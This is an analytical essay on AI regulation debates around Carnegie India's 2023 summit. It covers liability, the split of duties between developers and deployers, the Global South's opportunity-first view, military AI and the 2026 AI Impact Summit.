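Weaver wanted existing law to cover cases where risk-based rules failed. She said legislators were "not operating in a vacuum" because existing legal frameworks applied to AI. Claybaugh started from the same premise and advised looking for gaps in those frameworks.

Relying on existing law is sensible for everyday harms. A law against discrimination in lending can apply whether a clerk or a model turns down the applicant. But existing law is weakest in the cases most important to Weaver's argument. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* lists several difficulties for traditional liability, which mostly compensates people after an identifiable injury: AI harms tend to be systemic and large, their causes can be hard to prove, and some are still only risks of future injury. If a frontier model is too unpredictable for a regulator to assess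 beforehand, suing afterwards is a poor substitute. According to the same article, risk regulation brings "policy baggage" from other fields, so it is not a simple replacement for liability either.

This approach was already proving limited in India. In *India's AI Strategy*, an essay based on discussions at the summit, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) wrote that the government had responded to deepfakes with ad hoc advisories and legal threats while the problem persisted. They called for a classification of AI risks and of the types of companies that supply AI, and for liability rules with "safe harbor" protections, which shield companies from liability under certain conditions.

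Claybaugh had suggested that AI law separate the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, using data protection law as a model. European law distinguishes the "controller", who decides why and how to use personal data, from the "processor", who handles it on the controller's behalf. India's 2023 data protection law makes a similar distinction and calls the controller a "data fiduciary". Claybaugh saw the beginnings of such a division for AI in the G7's code of conduct. She thought businesses would be more comfortable adopting AI if they knew who was accountable for what, but accepted that AI also raised new problems that privacy law had not dealt with.

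The analogy works well for a bank that uses a chatbot to handle complaints. The bank chooses the purpose and knows its customers, so it should answer for using the chatbot badly. The analogy works less well for the developer of the underlying model. A data processor follows the controller's instructions, whereas a model's developer chooses the training data and safeguards before the bank is involved. A law that treated the developer as a mere processor would put responsibility on the bank, which usually can't inspect those choices.

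Open models complicate this further because Meta was already letting others download and modify its Llama models, and had little control over what they did afterward. A clear division of duties would protect Meta from blame for other people's changes. That is fair up to a point, but a developer that releases a model knowing others can remove its safeguards also bears some responsibility. The quotations don't show how Claybaugh would have divided responsibility in such cases.

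Legislators have mostly put the duties for the most capable models on developers, as in the state laws and the EU's requirement to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the scope of the European requirement is legally uncertain and depends on one definition. It recommends interpreting the requirement in light of its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily. Those incentives would matter most for incidents during a company's own tests, when there may be no deployer or customer to notice a problem.

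## Opportunity, risk and the Global South

Most of the dispute over frontier models was about what could go wrong. Johanna Weaver, who took part in it, said that much of the conversation in the Global South had been about "the opportunity of artificial intelligence", while most of it in the Global North had been about the risks, MediaNama reported.

Weaver's remark described what people talked about and doesn't imply that developing countries have less to fear from AI. Others soon treated the contrast as a difference in policy. In March 2024, participants in a closed-door discussion described a "risk-aversive" North and a "pro-innovation" South, according to Carnegie India's *Charting the Global Dialogue on Military AI* (2024).

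### Rules that enable

Rahul Matthan, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, applied the contrast to regulation, saying on the same panel, "The global south is thinking about regulation to enable benefit." India's data protection law and its debates about "techno-legal" infrastructure had concentrated on using data to empower people. He thought India would do itself a disservice if its rules did not let it take advantage of AI.

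Matthan thought a good rule makes it possible to do something useful, and he wasn't asking for less regulation. India's 2023 data protection law may be a good rule in this sense for AI developers, because it excludes publicly available personal data. Mohanty and Sahu think this may let developers train models on such data. That would help start-ups, but the law wouldn't protect the people whose data they used.

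Matthan discussed his book *The Third Way* at the summit on 5 December. According to Carnegie India's agenda, the book proposes putting regulatory principles "directly into the code" of digital systems so that companies can innovate without worrying about overstepping the rules.

India's account aggregator system is an example. Suppose a shopkeeper applies for a loan and the lender wants her bank statements. The lender requests them through an account aggregator, a company that the Reserve Bank of India licenses to pass financial data between institutions. The shopkeeper sees on her phone which records the lender wants, for what purpose and for how long, and she approves or refuses. Her approval becomes a digitally signed record that her bank's computers can check. The bank sends the statements only if the approval is valid, and it encrypts them so the aggregator can't read them. This check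 enforces the consent rule without an inspector. With the statements as evidence of her income, a shopkeeper who has no property to pledge may be able to borrow.

This works because a computer can check whether consent exists. Software can't easily tell whether the lender later uses the statements for something else, and judging whether a chatbot's medical advice is safe is harder still. Balaraman Ravindran, the computer scientist at IIT Madras who led the drafting of India's 2025 AI guidelines, accepted in a podcast interview that there are limits, saying "the technology is not there yet" (Singh and Ravindran, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, 2026). India therefore also had to consider self-regulation, voluntary commitments and incident reporting.

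### An Indian approach for other countries

Upasana Sharma, a co-convenor of the summit, and Shreya Ramann, a lawyer at Matthan's firm, make a fuller case in their essay for the summit. They too emphasise India's "homegrown techno-legal framework". They start by saying that many developing countries struggle to provide the large amounts of data and computing power needed to train AI, and that data from the Global North skews the models. Mohanty and Sahu give the example of India, where a scarcity of structured data in local languages leads to bias and underrepresentation.

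Sharma and Ramann argued that the United States, the EU and China had each tailored their approach to their own interests. They said India could do the same, and that its framework might suit other developing countries better. They also counted only four Global South countries among GPAI's 29 members, though they didn't name them. Counting Argentina, Brazil, India, Mexico and Senegal gives five, but developing countries were a small minority either way.

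Their most practical advice was that India "must clearly define its approach" before helping to create common rules. Officials instead asked for a global framework in December 2023 and published national guidelines almost two years later. In between, MeitY introduced and then withdrew its permission requirement for AI models, which set a poor example for other countries.

The essay is less convincing on why an Indian framework would suit other countries. India has a large software industry, a huge domestic market, and digital public infrastructure that took more than a decade to build. A small country with none of these may need protection from foreign suppliers more than it needs rules that help its own developers. Jaishankar said in 2025 that Global South countries look to India "for inspiration", but his example was digital public infrastructure (Outlook Business, *Global South Looks Upto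 India and its Role in Global AI Landscape*, 2025).

Sharma and Ramann also suggest that developing countries could use their growing populations to build large AI databases, but they warn that countries without strong data protection may see more misuse.

### Does the contrast hold?

It is accurate mainly as a description of emphasis. The risks that Sharma and Ramann list include market dominance, disinformation, misuse of generative AI, and unsafe or biased systems, all of which would have been familiar to European regulators.

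Approaches to regulation also did not divide neatly between North and South. In the essay's grouping, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan preferred self-regulation and guiding principles, while Brazil, like Canada and the EU, leaned towards strict legislation. India, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley Declaration. According to Mohanty and Sahu, India's representative at Bletchley said that innovation should not get ahead of regulation.

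People still differ in what they count as a risk. An unreliable AI doctor is mostly a danger to a patient with a good hospital nearby, but if there is no doctor within a day's travel, going without the AI may be dangerous too. Ravindran argues along these lines that existential risk is a reasonable topic for countries that don't depend on AI for basic services, but the wrong place to start in the Global South.

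But AI's failures do more harm when people depend on it for basic services. In December 2025, Carnegie India's director, Rudra Chaudhuri, said that 16 million Indian farmers were getting AI-driven guidance on their crops, according to The Tribune's *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025). He spoke on the sidelines of a Carnegie India event smaller than the 2023 summit. There, David Menezes of People+ai, an Indian non-profit initiative, warned that a farmer who acted on wrong advice could lose the year's crop, as Asianet Newsable reported. If that happened to one in a thousand of the 16 million, 16,000 farmers would lose a harvest.

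The countries that could gain the most from such services are often the least able to check them. Ravindran said that the Global South lacked the tools, datasets and benchmarks to test frontier models for local use, and even lacked an understanding of what safety would mean there. A test in English for American users won't show whether a model gives Marathi speakers bad advice about millet. Developing countries may also end up building on weaker open models, according to ORF America's notes on an event at which Matthan and Chaudhuri spoke. The notes recommend seeking guarantees that models will remain accessible despite geopolitical changes.

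I think this is the best objection to putting opportunity first, but it doesn't defeat Matthan's argument. A testing requirement that lets a health ministry trust a model is a rule that helps people benefit from it. The objection does mean that someone has to pay for the tests before millions of people rely on the model.

### The panel on risks and responsibilities

Ravindran also spoke on the 6 December panel "The Evolving AI Landscape: Risks and Responsibilities", which no known press report covers. His 2026 interview shows how he later weighed opportunity against risk, but it is not a record of what he said in 2023.

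He objected to opening a conversation with developing countries by mentioning "a 0.0001 percent existential risk", presumably a figure of speech. He was more worried about AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws on their own, which he said people had not expected and were alarming if countries were complacent. India would have to rely on foreign frontier models to defend its software, because its developers had concentrated on other uses of AI and it was not yet clear whether Indian models could defend it.

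That is a drawback of putting applications first. When the interviewer asked what fairer access would look like, now that two countries control the most capable models, Ravindran said he did not have a good answer. He suggested that India try to join those two countries, or use access to its large market as leverage.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who moderated the 2023 summit's opening panel on AI, has since put more weight on extreme risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment, he thinks people still don't take some of them, particularly loss of control, seriously enough.

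### Military AI

Carnegie India introduced the military session by saying that the Global North appeared "increasingly concerned" about the national security risks of military uses of generative AI. The main speaker was Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief. UNODA's notice of her speech does not describe her argument.

A podcast she recorded with the panel's moderator gives a better idea of her views, though it is not a record of the session. According to the episode notes for Bhandari and Nakamitsu's *Izumi Nakamitsu on Exploring the Geopolitics of Technology* (2023), evidence-based regulation can speed up the adoption of military AI, and a lack of regulation could hold the industry back. Private companies also have a role in governance, according to the notes, because most of the technology comes from their research.

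This is close to Matthan's argument, but it is less comforting when applied to weapons. Faster adoption of AI in a clinic is usually good for everyone, while in an army it may push a rival to respond. Participants in Carnegie India's March 2024 discussion warned that AI could shorten the time for decisions and lead to escalation and "flash wars".

India's disarmament ambassador, Anupam Ray, was on the panel, but no known press report quotes him. India's actions at the UN show the government's position more clearly. In October 2023 it introduced a draft resolution recognising that scientific advances can have both civilian and military uses, and stressed cooperation on peaceful ones, according to the *Statement by India during the thematic debate on Other Disarmament Measures* (2023) from its Permanent Mission to the UN. On 22 December 2023, about two weeks after the summit, the General Assembly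 adopted resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with India voting against. India also declined to endorse the outcome of a 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, an approach that CENJOWS, an Indian military think tank, called "wait and watch".

By June 2026, India's ambassador Charanjeet Singh had told a UN meeting in Geneva that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", as NDTV reported. He also wanted developing countries to have equitable access to AI, and warned against stigmatising the technology. These last two points apply the opportunity-first view to defence, where it is much weaker. Farmers lose nothing when farmers across the border get good crop advice, but a country's autonomous drones can endanger its neighbour's soldiers.

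In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particularly harmful weapons, agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The rules require consensus and may not be legally binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. Bot Mutiny describes the talks as a collapse because most governments had wanted a mandate for a binding treaty.

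Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the seven countries that led the push for that treaty. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, reported 98 supporters halfway through the conference. The United States and Russia, which already have the technology, were reluctant, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

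Autonomous weapons don't have to use generative AI, so this doesn't directly refute Carnegie India's description of the military debate in 2023. But concern about military AI wasn't confined to rich countries, and three Latin American governments wanted stricter rules than Washington did. In June, India was closer to the military powers' position. It wanted discussions to reflect "operational realities" and respect national jurisdictions.

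### The AI Impact Summit and its critics

Chaudhuri summarised the opportunity-first view at an event in December 2025. He said that Americans and Chinese often discussed superintelligence, while India cared about what AI could do now for farmers, patients and students. He accepted that there would be some regulation, but did not think the government wanted to regulate AI "as the innovation curve is developing". Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025* (2025) describes the event as an official preliminary to the AI Impact Summit.

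At that summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman said early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He also warned that concentrating AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin", a stronger version of Abhishek Singh's fear in 2023. Microsoft's Brad Smith said his company was on pace to spend $50 billion on AI infrastructure in the Global South by the end of the decade.

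Some Western coverage suggested that India had pushed safety aside. Ravindran, who led the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, disagreed, saying that more than 60% of the events dealt with safety and related matters. But his count includes access and cross-border collaboration, so it doesn't show how much time went to safety itself.

The working group produced a guidance note on AI governance that 22 countries endorsed, and a plan for the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tests and benchmarks suited to places with few resources. The Commons addresses the gap in testing that Ravindran described, but it did not attract enough money to develop new tests, so for now it will only collect existing ones. AI companies also promised to consider the Global South and publish figures on how people use their models, though two declined to sign. Ravindran said the organisers had kept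 these commitments "lightweight".

Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami of IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, are more critical. They told Kalia, in *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI*, that the spread of AI "is not an intrinsic public good" and that India's light-touch approach put the market first. They said Indian law did not deal with AI systems that profile or harm whole groups, such as women or caste communities. They want a general law applying constitutional rights to the use of AI, and continuous checks on products after release, because harms often appear only once people use them.

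Gurumurthy and Chami also reject the idea that existential risk from AI is inevitable, so they aren't calling for a return to Bletchley's agenda. They approve of linking AI to DPI, but they argue that India's data systems for health and agriculture don't sufficiently limit the purposes for which anyone may use the data. The account aggregator system, by contrast, at least makes a lender state its purpose before it gets a shopkeeper's records.
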